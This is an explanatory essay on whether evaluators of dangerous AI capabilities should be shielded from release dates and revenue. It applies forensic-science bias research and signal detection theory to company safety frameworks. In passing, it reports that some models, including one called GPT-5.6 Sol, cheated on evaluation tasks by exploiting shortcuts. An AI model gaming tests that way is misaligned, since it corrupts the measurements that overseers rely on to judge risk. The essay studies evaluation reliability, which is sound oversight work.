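# Should dangerous capability evaluators be shielded from release dates and commercial stakes?

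## How evaluators judge whether an AI model is dangerous

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could give serious help with catastrophic harm, such as making a biological weapon or mounting a major cyberattack. The companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests before releasing a new model and invite outsiders to run some as well. If evaluators find a model dangerous enough, the company's own rules call for stronger safeguards and sometimes a halt, which can cost the company a lot of money. Evaluators often know when the company hopes to release the model and how much a delay would cost.

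A fingerprint examiner who knows that the suspect has confessed may be more likely to see a match, and some forensic laboratories now withhold such details. Shielding AI evaluators would similarly mean withholding information that has no bearing on a model's abilities, either permanently or until they have recorded their judgment. Whether this would help depends first on how evaluators reach that judgment.

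*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington policy institute CSIS, treats a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A model that explains basic virology might therefore help a novice, but not a state weapons programme that already has money, materials and trained staff.

### Thresholds, safeguards and release

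A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a company's own rules require stronger safeguards or a halt. Companies set out their thresholds in documents usually called safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole engineering process through connected equipment without a human.

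OpenAI commits not to release a model it rates High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a model it rates Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

Most company frameworks have two steps, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The company first judges whether the model crosses a threshold and then, if it does, whether the safeguards are good enough. The company can therefore still release a model that crosses a threshold, but doing so takes more engineering work, more time and tighter limits on access.

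Anthropic has loosened the link between crossing a threshold and the consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic declines to commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. Its reason is that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

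In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also writing a new version of its framework. These documents matter outside the companies too, since lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them, as GovAI points out. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate document on how its practices correspond to the Californian and European rules.

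### One evaluation, step by step

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well a model called Astra could carry out cyberattacks, and published an unusual amount about how it reached its conclusion. Evaluations of biological capabilities can provide evidence on points where the Astra case offers little.

Evaluators start from a threat scenario, which specifies an actor, a harmful outcome, and the obstacle that now prevents the actor from causing it. For Astra, the scenario came from the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways for a model to reach that threshold. The model could find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help. Or it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target,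 given only a high-level goal. The threshold doesn't define "many" or "well protected", so the evaluator has to decide how many systems are enough and which ones qualify.

Evaluators can't safely test a model's attacks on a working power grid, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that stand in for the real thing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. The evaluators worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In expert-led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, Astra found new flaws in both and chained them into working attacks. These results are strong evidence, but evaluators must still judge whether success against one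 browser and one operating system extends to "many" critical systems.

In biology, the choice of proxy can nearly determine an evaluator's conclusion. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a hands-on trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed the multistage procedure, though a trial of that size can miss a moderate effect. An evaluator who gives more weight to written protocols will be more alarmed than one who waits for lab results, and neither is clearly wrong.

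Evaluators then try to get the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training, a process called elicitation. OpenAI says it aims to approximate what a determined attacker could extract, so it tests at the highest settings and with a version of the model that rarely refuses. It is hard to know when to stop. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, which raised a model's budget on simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Tokens are the small chunks of text that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget tested.

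OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. An evaluator who stops early will tend to underrate the model and produce a false clearance, which is a report that a model is below a capability threshold when it is above it.

Scoring often requires people to decide, case by case, which successes and failures are genuine. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimates the longest task a model can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. For GPT-5.4, the first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Removing those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. Keeping them would have risked a false alarm, a report that a model is above a capability threshold when it is below it.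 Other corrections raise the score, for instance when a model refused a task it could have done or when the task had no solution.

The evaluator also needs a baseline, since the concern is what the model adds to what people could already do. In an uplift trial, evaluators compare people who have the model with people who do not. Anthropic ran two of these trials in biology for its model Claude Mythos Preview, alongside automated tests and probing by experts. A more recent baseline makes the model's contribution look smaller. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Baselines probably mattered less for Astra, because the Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes what a model can do regardless of what people could already do.

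Evaluators then have to draw a conclusion from the results. OpenAI decides in advance which scores on its automated tests should raise concern, but those scores alone do not determine the conclusion. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, applies what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment" to all the evidence, and the company's top leadership can accept or reject its recommendations. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in any detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

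An evaluator's decision criterion is the amount of evidence they require before saying that a model has crossed a capability threshold. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it tightened security on that basis. On 1 September, after more tests, it announced that Astra did meet the threshold. Someone with a low decision criterion would have acted on the first announcement, while someone with a high one would have waited more than three weeks longer, until the capability was demonstrated.

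In this instance the evaluators reached a conclusion that went against OpenAI's commercial interests, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It released the model on 3 September with stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). But there is little to dispute when a model breaks out of a hardened browser. Evaluators have the most discretion when a model is close to a threshold, as Claude Mythos 5 seems to have been. Anthropic judged that it did not cross the threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic reached the same verdict on the next version, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that most of the determination depended on sessions in which experts and non-experts probed the model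 and assessed the quality of its help. People therefore had to weigh conflicting evidence, though this does not show that Anthropic reached the wrong answer.

### Who the evaluators are and what they know

Company staff carry out the assessments that the frameworks rely on, and they can learn of release plans through their ordinary work. At OpenAI, they test what the company calls a deployment candidate and report to the Safety Advisory Group, which also decides whether the safeguards are sufficient for the proposed release. OpenAI asks the group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still addressing severe risks. The group would have difficulty doing this without knowing what its recommendations might disrupt.

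Outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test models too. OpenAI uses outsiders to run independent evaluations, review its methods, and try the model on real tasks from their own fields. The company generally decides when to bring them in and how deeply to involve them. Testers tend to get access shortly before release, in some recent cases only days before, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They can therefore guess the release date from their deadline, even if nobody mentions it. Outside testers also have their own stake, because companies grant access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side".

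Government institutes are in a similar position when they test before release. UK AISI sees independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses, and thinks the science is too young to certify any system as safe. Governments may also hear about release plans directly. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It is unclear whether the government's own testers were told, though they could read about the delay once the story was published.

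The newest kind of evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors", but many safety researchers think the arrangement gives much less access than the company had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The closer these assessors' access is to an employee's, the more they are likely to learn about release dates and revenue.

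### The case for shielding

The argument for keeping this knowledge from evaluators has four premises.

1. The judgment that a model has or has not crossed a capability threshold leaves room for discretion.
2. Discretionary judgments drift towards the answer that the expert knows others expect.
3. Release dates and commercial stakes carry no information about what the model can do.
4. Shielding is feasible, and it costs less than it gains.

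If all four premises hold, AI companies should keep release dates and commercial stakes from the people who judge a model's capabilities, at least until those people have recorded their judgment. The second premise concerns contextual bias, the unintended influence of irrelevant information on an expert's judgment, which could affect even an evaluator who is trying hard to be fair. The third depends on a stricter test of irrelevance than the everyday one, because a release date can affect how much testing gets done without changing what the model can do. The fourth is partly a comparison with other uses of the same effort, so someone could accept the first three and still prefer to spend the money on longer testing.

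## Which information is irrelevant to a capability judgment

A release date seems to have no bearing on what a model can do, but the number of days an evaluator had for testing matters a great deal in judging its capabilities. Forensic scientists have a definition of irrelevance that covers the release date but not the testing time.

### The forensic definition

The US National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* (2015) defines information as task-relevant if an analyst needs it to draw conclusions about the question at hand, from the evidence assigned for examination, by correctly applying an accepted method. All other information is task-irrelevant.

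The criminologist William Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, expresses this in terms of probability. Take a fingerprint examiner who compares a print from a crime scene with a suspect's print. Let H be the hypothesis that both came from the same finger, A the hypothesis that they came from different fingers, and E the features the examiner sees in the two prints. Then p(E|H) is the probability of seeing those features if H is true, and p(E|A) is the probability of seeing them if A is true. Let CI be some further fact about the case, such as where the police found the print. That fact is irrelevant if both of these equalities hold:

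p(E|H,CI) = p(E|H) and p(E|A,CI) = p(E|A).

A fact is irrelevant to a capability judgment if and only if learning it doesn't change how likely the observed features are under either hypothesis.

Suppose the police lifted a fingerprint from a curved surface. The curve is relevant because it may have distorted the print. Two prints from the same finger are then more likely to look different, so the examiner should give less weight to a mismatch. If the police collected a suspect's shoe six months after a shoeprint was made, the delay is also relevant, because the sole will have worn down. A confession is irrelevant because, if the suspect left the print, the two prints should look alike whether or not the suspect confessed. Thompson also counts as irrelevant the suspect's criminal record, the police's belief in the suspect's guilt, and another examiner's match on a different item from the same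 scene.

A confession is still evidence of guilt, of course. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes clear where it belongs:

p(H|E) / p(A|E) = [p(H) / p(A)] × [p(E|H) / p(E|A)].

The left side is the odds on H after the examination. The first factor on the right is the odds before it, and the second factor, the likelihood ratio, is the strength of the evidence. The examiner's job is to judge the likelihood ratio and leave the rest to the police, prosecutors and jurors. A confession, which changes the odds before the examination, can therefore be irrelevant to the examiner but very important to the jury.

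### The same definition for an AI model

For a dangerous capability evaluation, let H be the hypothesis that the model is above the capability threshold and A the hypothesis that it is below. E is the raw results, such as scores, transcripts and success rates in an uplift trial. E excludes the evaluator's verdict because the verdict might be biased.

One adjustment is necessary. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that results depend on more than the model. They also depend on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat scenario and the way evaluators sample the model's answers, and changing any of these can change the score while the model stays the same. So the comparison should hold the procedure fixed. Writing P for everything the evaluators actually did, a fact is irrelevant if

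p(E|H,P,CI) = p(E|H,P) and p(E|A,P,CI) = p(E|A,P).

If evaluators try less hard when they hear that a launch is urgent, low scores will be more common before urgent launches, even for dangerous models. Without P, the definition would then wrongly count urgency as relevant. Once P includes how hard the evaluators tried, urgency adds no further information about what the model can do.

The table applies this to nine things an evaluator might know.

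| Information | Does it change how likely the results are? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | No | Irrelevant |
| Expected revenue | No | Irrelevant |
| A rival's launch | No, if the baseline is fixed | Irrelevant in most cases |
| Chief executive's expectation | No, though data behind it might | Irrelevant |
| Previous model's result | The verdict does not; the detailed scores can | Mixed |
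| Another evaluator's result | The verdict does not; a flaw found in the tests does | Mixed |
| Training compute | Very little | Irrelevant to scoring, useful for planning |
| Planned safeguards | Only if they are active in the version under test | Irrelevant to capability, needed for the release decision |
| Days allowed for testing | Yes | Relevant |

A rival's launch would be relevant to a capability judgment if a company measured its model against what people can already get today, because a strong rival model would reduce how much the new one adds. OpenAI's baseline and Anthropic's example baseline are both fixed at a past year, so a rival's launch would not affect them.

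If a chief executive expects a low result because of an internal test the evaluators haven't seen, the evaluators should get the test data but not the expectation. The same distinction applies to another evaluator's work. If that evaluator found that the model could read the hidden answers to a task, anyone using the same task needs to know that, but not whether the evaluator cleared the model.

Training compute, the amount of computation used to build the model, is harder to classify because it is useful to the person who plans the tests but not to the person who grades the transcripts. A model trained with ten times as much compute as its predecessor is more likely to be dangerous, which is a good reason to test it for longer. But a transcript that would let a novice recover a virus is equally alarming however much compute went into training the model.

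An evaluator may mistakenly feel that a borderline result hardly matters because the company plans to add filters before release. In most company frameworks, judging whether those filters are good enough is a second step, which can be done properly only if the evaluator has first judged the model's capabilities honestly.

A lot of inside information is relevant to a capability judgment, and shielding would be harmful if it also kept that information from evaluators. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) gives an example from its evaluation of GPT-5. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Such answers help an evaluator judge what a low score means.

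Letting each evaluator decide alone which information is relevant would be a mistake. CSAFE's *What do Forensic Analysts Consider Relevant to their Decision Making?* (2019) summarises a survey in which 183 forensic analysts from four disciplines rated 16 types of case information as essential, irrelevant, or something they would review if available. Of the 64 combinations of discipline and information type, the analysts agreed completely on three and directly contradicted each other on 45. Even so, more than three quarters of analysts gave the same answer on 36 combinations. Crime scene investigators, who gather evidence rather than analyse it, disagreed most, which fits the idea that relevance depends on the task. AI evaluators have less shared training than fingerprint examiners, so they would probably disagree at least as much, and someone would have to decide which information is relevant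 before testing starts.

### Testing days and the reason for the deadline

The strongest practical objection to shielding is that evaluators need to know their deadline to plan. That is true, and the number of days they have is also relevant under the definition. A short test gives them less chance to draw out a capability, which makes a low score more likely even if the model is dangerous.

Kaur's formula for a test that finds nothing shows how much this can matter. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial elicits the dangerous behaviour from a model above the capability threshold, and q₀ the chance that it appears to do so from a model below it. After n independent trials without a success, the likelihood ratio is

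[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Suppose that one trial is a day of expert elicitation, with q₁ at 20% and q₀ at 2%, and that the evaluators start from even odds. After three days without a success, the likelihood ratio is about 0.54, which leaves a 35% chance that the model is above the capability threshold. After fifteen such days, the ratio is about 0.05 and the chance is below 5%. An evaluator with fifteen days could reasonably report that the model is probably below the threshold, while one with three days should report that the test was inconclusive. This calculation treats the days as independent, but people reuse their ideas, so in practice the extra days would help somewhat less.

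Good evidence shows that effort changes results, at least in cybersecurity. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved around 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. On a longer simulated attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, and AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work. A larger token budget doesn't always require more days, because evaluators can run many attempts at once, but a long single attempt takes time and so does fixing a faulty test. UK AISI lists caps on time, steps, tokens and spending as limits that can hide ability.

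The reason for the deadline is irrelevant to the capability judgment. The company may have allowed three days because a rival launches on Friday, because investors expect revenue this quarter, or because rented computers are only available for that long. The likelihood ratio after three days is 0.54 in every case. Two evaluators who had the same three days and saw the same transcripts should reach the same judgment, even if only one knows about the rival.

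Knowing the commercial stakes could also do harm before evaluators reach a judgment, by changing which tests they run. Epstein (2021), in *Experts Are Not Immune from Cognitive Biases*, describes a toxicology example from the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror. A laboratory learns that a dead person had a history of heroin use, so it goes straight to measuring heroin-type drugs and skips the standard screening, which might have detected another drug, such as fentanyl. An AI evaluator who hears that the company badly needs a quick clearance might similarly try the obvious prompts and skip those that need more resources.

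The planning objection has also come up in forensic science. A commenter asked the National Commission on Forensic Science whether an analyst could talk to a detective about which items to test first. The Commission replied that a case manager should handle priorities, or that laboratories should find another way to shield the analyst from irrelevant information. It also accepted that information needed to choose the examinations is relevant, at least at the initial stage. For an AI model, an information manager (the person who knows the full context and decides what evaluators learn and when) could give the evaluators enough information to plan by telling them that they have nine working days and a certain computing budget, and that cybersecurity comes first.

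Evaluators sometimes need to know the reason for a deadline. If testing ends on Friday because the company will then train the model further, the results may not apply to the version it releases. The information manager can tell evaluators about the further training without mentioning the launch.

Evaluators who are told the deadline but not the reason for it may still guess that a very short test means a hurried launch, and if testing always ends a week before release, they can work out the date. Guaranteed testing periods would weaken the link between the testing schedule and the release. The reason for the deadline is relevant to people who later audit the evaluation, because they are judging how well the evaluators worked. No record of the procedure is complete, so auditors who wonder whether the evaluators gave up early may want to know about the rival's launch.

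### The previous model's result

It is harder to decide whether the previous model's result is irrelevant, because evaluators have good reasons to use it. If a new model is a small update to one that was well below the capability threshold, the new model is probably below it too. METR (2026) relied on similar reasoning when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated so often on METR's software tasks that its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. Counting the attempts that involved cheating as failures gave about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

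METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion seems reasonable, and METR was open about its reasoning, but its own test provided little of the evidence. A reader who took METR's verdict as independent confirmation of OpenAI's scores would be counting those scores twice.

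Thompson and others worry that jurors may count a confession twice, because they have already heard about it and may not realise that it influenced the examiner who declared a match. The same could happen with an AI model. Suppose the previous result makes it 10 to 1 that the new model is below the capability threshold, and the new tests alone favour "below" by 3 to 1. Together they give 30 to 1, or about a 3% chance that the model is above. But the previous result might reassure the evaluator, who then reads the ambiguous transcripts generously and reports that the tests favour "below" by 10 to 1. A committee that combines this report with the previous result counts that result twice and gets 100 to 1, or about a 1% chance that the model is above.

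Some forensic researchers are less worried about irrelevant context. Curley, Munro and colleagues argue in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* that it doesn't always lead to error and may sometimes make experts more accurate. This could well be true of individual verdicts, since an evaluator who relies on past results will usually be right if most new models are below the capability threshold. Thompson replies that experts can become more accurate while the system that relies on them becomes less so, which is known as the "criminalist's paradox". He uses an error-rate model to show that even small shifts in an examiner's decision criterion can greatly weaken the evidence. For AI companies, relying on past results will also fail with the first model that really is dangerous, which is largely what the tests exist to catch.

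If a company relied mostly on findings about earlier models, wrongly clearing one model would also make it more likely to wrongly clear the next. When METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a "low-risk incremental improvement", it built on its earlier finding that small developments of models like GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain risks. But it also measured the new model's time horizon, at about 2 hours 42 minutes, so its conclusion didn't rest only on the earlier finding.

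The previous model's detailed scores also help evaluators check the test itself. If the new model does much worse than the old one on the same tasks, the evaluators may have set something up badly, which would make a low score weaker evidence of the model's true ability. But a drop doesn't prove that there was a mistake, since AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests.

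The best approach is probably to control the order in which evaluators consider the evidence. They could first record what the new tests alone show, then use the old scores to check the setup, and only then consider the earlier verdict. They would lose no information, and a committee could see how much each source contributed to the judgment.

### Other causes of a wrong report

Shielding addresses contextual bias, but evaluators can clear a dangerous model for other reasons, the simplest of which is lack of time. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that testing before release sometimes takes place under significant time constraints. Even an unbiased evaluator will miss things in three days, and hiding the launch date doesn't give them more time.

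A conflict of interest comes from a person's situation, whether or not it affects their judgment. An employee with company shares has one even if all their verdicts are correct. Contextual bias can affect people with no stake in the release. A visiting academic who hears that everyone expects the model to pass may read an unclear transcript more leniently.

Open pressure is an attempt to change a report that the evaluator knows about. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, describes prosecutors who go back to forensic experts and ask them to reconsider their conclusions or "just" reword parts of a report. AI companies sometimes have the means to apply such pressure. Under METR's agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would only check for confidential material,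 and says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Hiding the release date from METR's staff would not have changed OpenAI's legal right to block those conclusions.

An evaluator who deliberately misreports knows the right answer and writes down another. Dror's example is firearms examiners who avoid reporting that a gun can be ruled out. He considers unintended bias the greater concern because it is more common, harder to detect, and affects honest and competent people who don't know it is happening.

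An experiment could isolate contextual bias from most other influences on evaluators' verdicts. Researchers would randomly split evaluators into two groups, give both the same transcripts, tell only one group about the planned launch, and compare their confidential verdicts. Both groups would have the same amount of evidence and no one pressuring them, so a consistent difference would be hard to explain except by the launch information.

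### Release dates among Dror's eight sources of bias

Dror sorts the sources of bias in expert judgment into eight levels. The first three come from the particular case, the next four from the person handling it, and the last from human nature. His examples come from policing and the courts, but each has a plausible counterpart in AI evaluation.

1. **Data.** The evidence itself can provoke emotion, as photographs of a violent crime do. A fluent transcript about growing a pathogen might do the same.
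2. **Reference materials.** An examiner who sees the suspect's print first may look for its features in the print from the scene. A grader who reads the model answer first may find it in a vague response.
3. **Contextual information.** This covers irrelevant facts about the case, such as a criminal record.
4. **Base rate.** Experts come to expect what they have usually seen. An evaluator who has cleared ten models in a row may expect to clear the eleventh.
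5. **Organisational factors.** These include workplace pressures and culture, and the allegiance effect, the tendency to favour the side that retained the expert.
6. **Training and education.** A virologist and a software engineer may notice different things in the same transcript.
7. **Personal factors.** Beliefs, ideology and past experience matter here, including strong views about how dangerous AI is.
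8. **Human nature.** Everyone pays selective attention and looks for confirmation of what they already think.

A model's planned release date belongs at level 3, with the expected revenue and the rival's launch. But it also reflects what the company wants, so it belongs at level 5 too. Dror says his sources can overlap. DiCiro and Sreenivasan (2025), in *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert*, found the same overlap when they applied his scheme to psychiatrists and psychologists who assess defendants. An administrator's unusual interest in a prominent case, or a standing target for the share of findings in one direction, can signal which outcome the institution expects.

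An information manager can shield evaluators from much of level 3 by withholding a particular model's launch date and revenue forecast. Shielding them from level 5 is much harder, because evaluators at an AI company know who employs them and that the company earns money by releasing models.

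## How a small shift in judgment changes the error rate

An evaluator who knows that a valuable launch is waiting may demand slightly more evidence before calling a model dangerous. Even a modest shift like this can double the number of dangerous models that pass. Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people tell a signal from noise, explains why.

### Two curves and a decision criterion

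*How to make better forensic decisions* (Albright, 2022) uses the example of a vibrating phone. Its owner feels many faint sensations during the day, and a few of them come from calls. Calls usually feel stronger, but a weak buzz can feel the same as a rustle of clothing. A graph of how often each strength of sensation occurs would show two bell curves, one for calls and one for everything else. Where the curves overlap, no rule can sort every sensation correctly.

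The owner has to pick a decision criterion and reach for the phone only when a sensation exceeds it. Someone expecting an important call sets the criterion low and catches nearly every call, but often reaches for the phone when nobody is calling. Setting it high, as someone who hates interruptions does, leads to missed calls.

The error rate also depends on sensitivity, the distance between the two curves. In AI evaluation, better elicitation should increase sensitivity, because it raises the scores of dangerous models more than those of safe ones. A committee that receives only a verdict can't tell how sensitive the evaluators were or where they set their criterion. Albright makes the same complaint about courts, which may not know whether a match came from a skilled, strict examiner or an unskilled, lenient one.

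### Thompson's model of fingerprint examiners

Thompson fitted two such curves to the results of the most extensive accuracy study of fingerprint examiners, by Ulery and colleagues. One curve describes how similar two prints look when they come from different fingers, and the other when they come from the same finger. Thompson centred the different-finger curve on 0 and used its standard deviation, a measure of spread, as the unit. The same-finger curve then centred on 3.52 and had a standard deviation of 1.54. Examiners reported an identification when the similarity exceeded 2.97, an exclusion when it fell below 1.21, and an inconclusive result when it fell in between.

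With the criterion at 2.97, an examiner is about 500 times more likely to report an identification when two prints come from the same finger than when they come from different fingers. The ratio falls to about 250 at 2.75 and about 39 at 2.0. An examiner who lowers the criterion from 2.97 to 2.0 makes about a third more correct identifications but roughly fifteen times as many false ones, because the criterion moves from the thin tail of the different-finger curve towards its thicker part.

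Thompson then placed the examiner in a simple legal system. An eyewitness picks out 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if both the witness and the examiner identify the suspect, and acquits if the witness doesn't or if the examiner reports an exclusion. If the witness identifies the suspect but the prints are inconclusive, the court convicts half the time. When the examiner lowers the identification criterion from 3 to 2, and the exclusion criterion by the same amount, the court convicts 74% of guilty suspects instead of 62%, but it also convicts 6.3% of innocent suspects instead of 1.6%.

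These are illustrations, not estimates for any real court, and Thompson says that little is known about where examiners set their criteria in casework. Examiners may well set them differently when they know they are in a study, and then the study's error rates won't carry over to casework. Likewise, AI evaluators' good results on a practice set of models with no launch attached may not carry over to models awaiting release.

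### The same shift in an AI evaluation

An examiner who knows that a suspect has confessed needs less evidence to declare a match, which makes the match less reliable. A valuable launch would have the opposite effect on an AI evaluator, who would need more evidence to call a model dangerous, so a clearance would be less reliable.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose evaluators condense what they learn about a model into one score. Safe models average 0 and dangerous ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and one model in five is dangerous. Evaluators flag a model as dangerous if its score exceeds their criterion and otherwise clear it.

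| Criterion | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Share of cleared models that are dangerous | Share of flagged models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 7.6% | 72% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 11.3% | 85% |

With the criterion at 1, a safe model is 5.3 times as likely to be cleared as a dangerous one. At 2, it is only about twice as likely, so the committee learns much less from a clearance.

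From inside a company, this drift could look like progress because false alarms become rare and a larger share of the warnings are correct. Staff notice a false alarm because it delays a launch, but they may not discover a false clearance until someone misuses the model, if they ever do.

A criterion also implies a view about how bad each kind of error is. In this example, a score of x is e^(2x − 2) times likelier from a dangerous model than from a safe one. Let L be how many times worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to flag a safe one. The criterion that minimises the expected cost of errors is the score at which

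e^(2x − 2) = 4 / L,

where the 4 comes from there being four safe models for every dangerous one. A criterion of 1 is therefore right if L is 4, and a criterion of 1.5 if L is about 1.5. A criterion of 2 is right only if L is about a half, which means that a false alarm is twice as bad as clearing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Few evaluators would defend that view, but an evaluator whose criterion has drifted never has to state it.

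Nobody knows how far a launch date shifts a real evaluator's criterion, and half a standard deviation is a guess. Improving the tests could matter more than correcting the criterion. If better elicitation raised the average score of dangerous models from 2 to 3, evaluators with a criterion of 1.5 would miss 7% of them instead of 31%. If the criterion moved back to 1 but the tests didn't improve, they would miss 16%.

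### Whether context can make experts more accurate

In the invented example, moving the criterion from 1 to 1.5 raises the share of correct verdicts from 84% to 88%, because most models are safe and the evaluators now flag fewer of them by mistake.

Curley and colleagues make a related argument about forensic science. They point out that in real casework, unlike in most experiments, more than half of the samples examiners compare probably match. Context that favours the prosecution would then often move an examiner towards the correct answer. They also cite the argument that an examiner who combines the facts of the case with the prints is rational, since Bayes' rule requires prior beliefs as well as evidence.

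Thompson concedes part of this. In his model legal system, he scored each correct verdict +1, each false acquittal −1 and each false conviction −10. If 90% of suspects are guilty, lowering the identification criterion from 3.5 to 1.75 raises the total score from 15 to 49, because the court convicts many more guilty people. If only 10% are guilty, the same change cuts the total from 85 to 15. An examiner who could reliably tell which kind of case they had might therefore do some good by adjusting the criterion.

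Similarly, if only one AI model in a hundred were dangerous, the best criterion in the invented example would rise to about 2.1 for someone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. It would be about 1 again for someone who thinks a miss is a hundred times as bad. That ratio doesn't seem too high when the harms include thousands of deaths.

Thompson still opposes letting examiners adjust their criteria case by case. Examiners hear about the other evidence mostly from police and prosecutors, who may give a slanted account, and weighing the whole case isn't an examiner's job. A lower criterion also puts innocent people at greater risk, even if it reduces total errors. He argues that examiners who adjust their criteria anyway should at least disclose it.

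The argument that context makes evaluators more accurate is even weaker for commercial stakes, because the context has to predict the truth. A confession usually predicts guilt, but a high revenue forecast isn't evidence that a model is safe. If anything, it probably suggests more danger, since more capable models tend to be both more valuable and more dangerous. An evaluator who became more lenient before valuable launches would probably be lenient with the more dangerous models.

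### Double counting in a release committee

Some context, such as another team's finding that a model is safe, does predict the truth. The objection to showing it to evaluators is the criminalist's paradox. *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (Thompson, 2011) illustrates the paradox with an examiner who can't decide whether a smudged print matches a suspect's. The examiner reports a match only after hearing that the suspect has confessed, so the match isn't independent of the confession.

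This can cause serious errors when the context is wrong. A Texas jury convicted Josiah Sutton of rape based on the victim's identification and a DNA analyst's finding that he might have contributed to the sample. The analyst knew about the identification before running the test, and the victim knew about the DNA result when she testified. Later DNA testing exonerated Sutton.

Good evidence can cause the same problem. Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, discuss a fingerprint examiner who knows the result of a reliable DNA test. Using that result makes the examiner's conclusion more reliable, but the judge needs the two results to be independent to avoid counting the DNA twice. Kukucka (2020), in *People who live in ivory towers shouldn't throw stones*, notes that a person with no training could achieve respectable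 accuracy on fingerprints by copying the DNA result, though that person's opinion would add no evidence beyond the DNA test.

Suppose a release committee receives clearances from a company team and an outside team, both with the invented curves above and a criterion of 1. If the teams' errors are independent, each clearance multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 5.3. Starting from odds of 4 to 1, the committee reaches about 112 to 1, or a 0.9% chance that the model is dangerous. But if the outside team heard the company's verdict and went along with it, the second clearance adds nothing and the chance is still 4.5%. A committee that assumed the errors were independent would then underestimate the risk by a factor of five. Real evaluators would probably fall between these cases, since the earlier verdict would sway them but they wouldn't just copy it.

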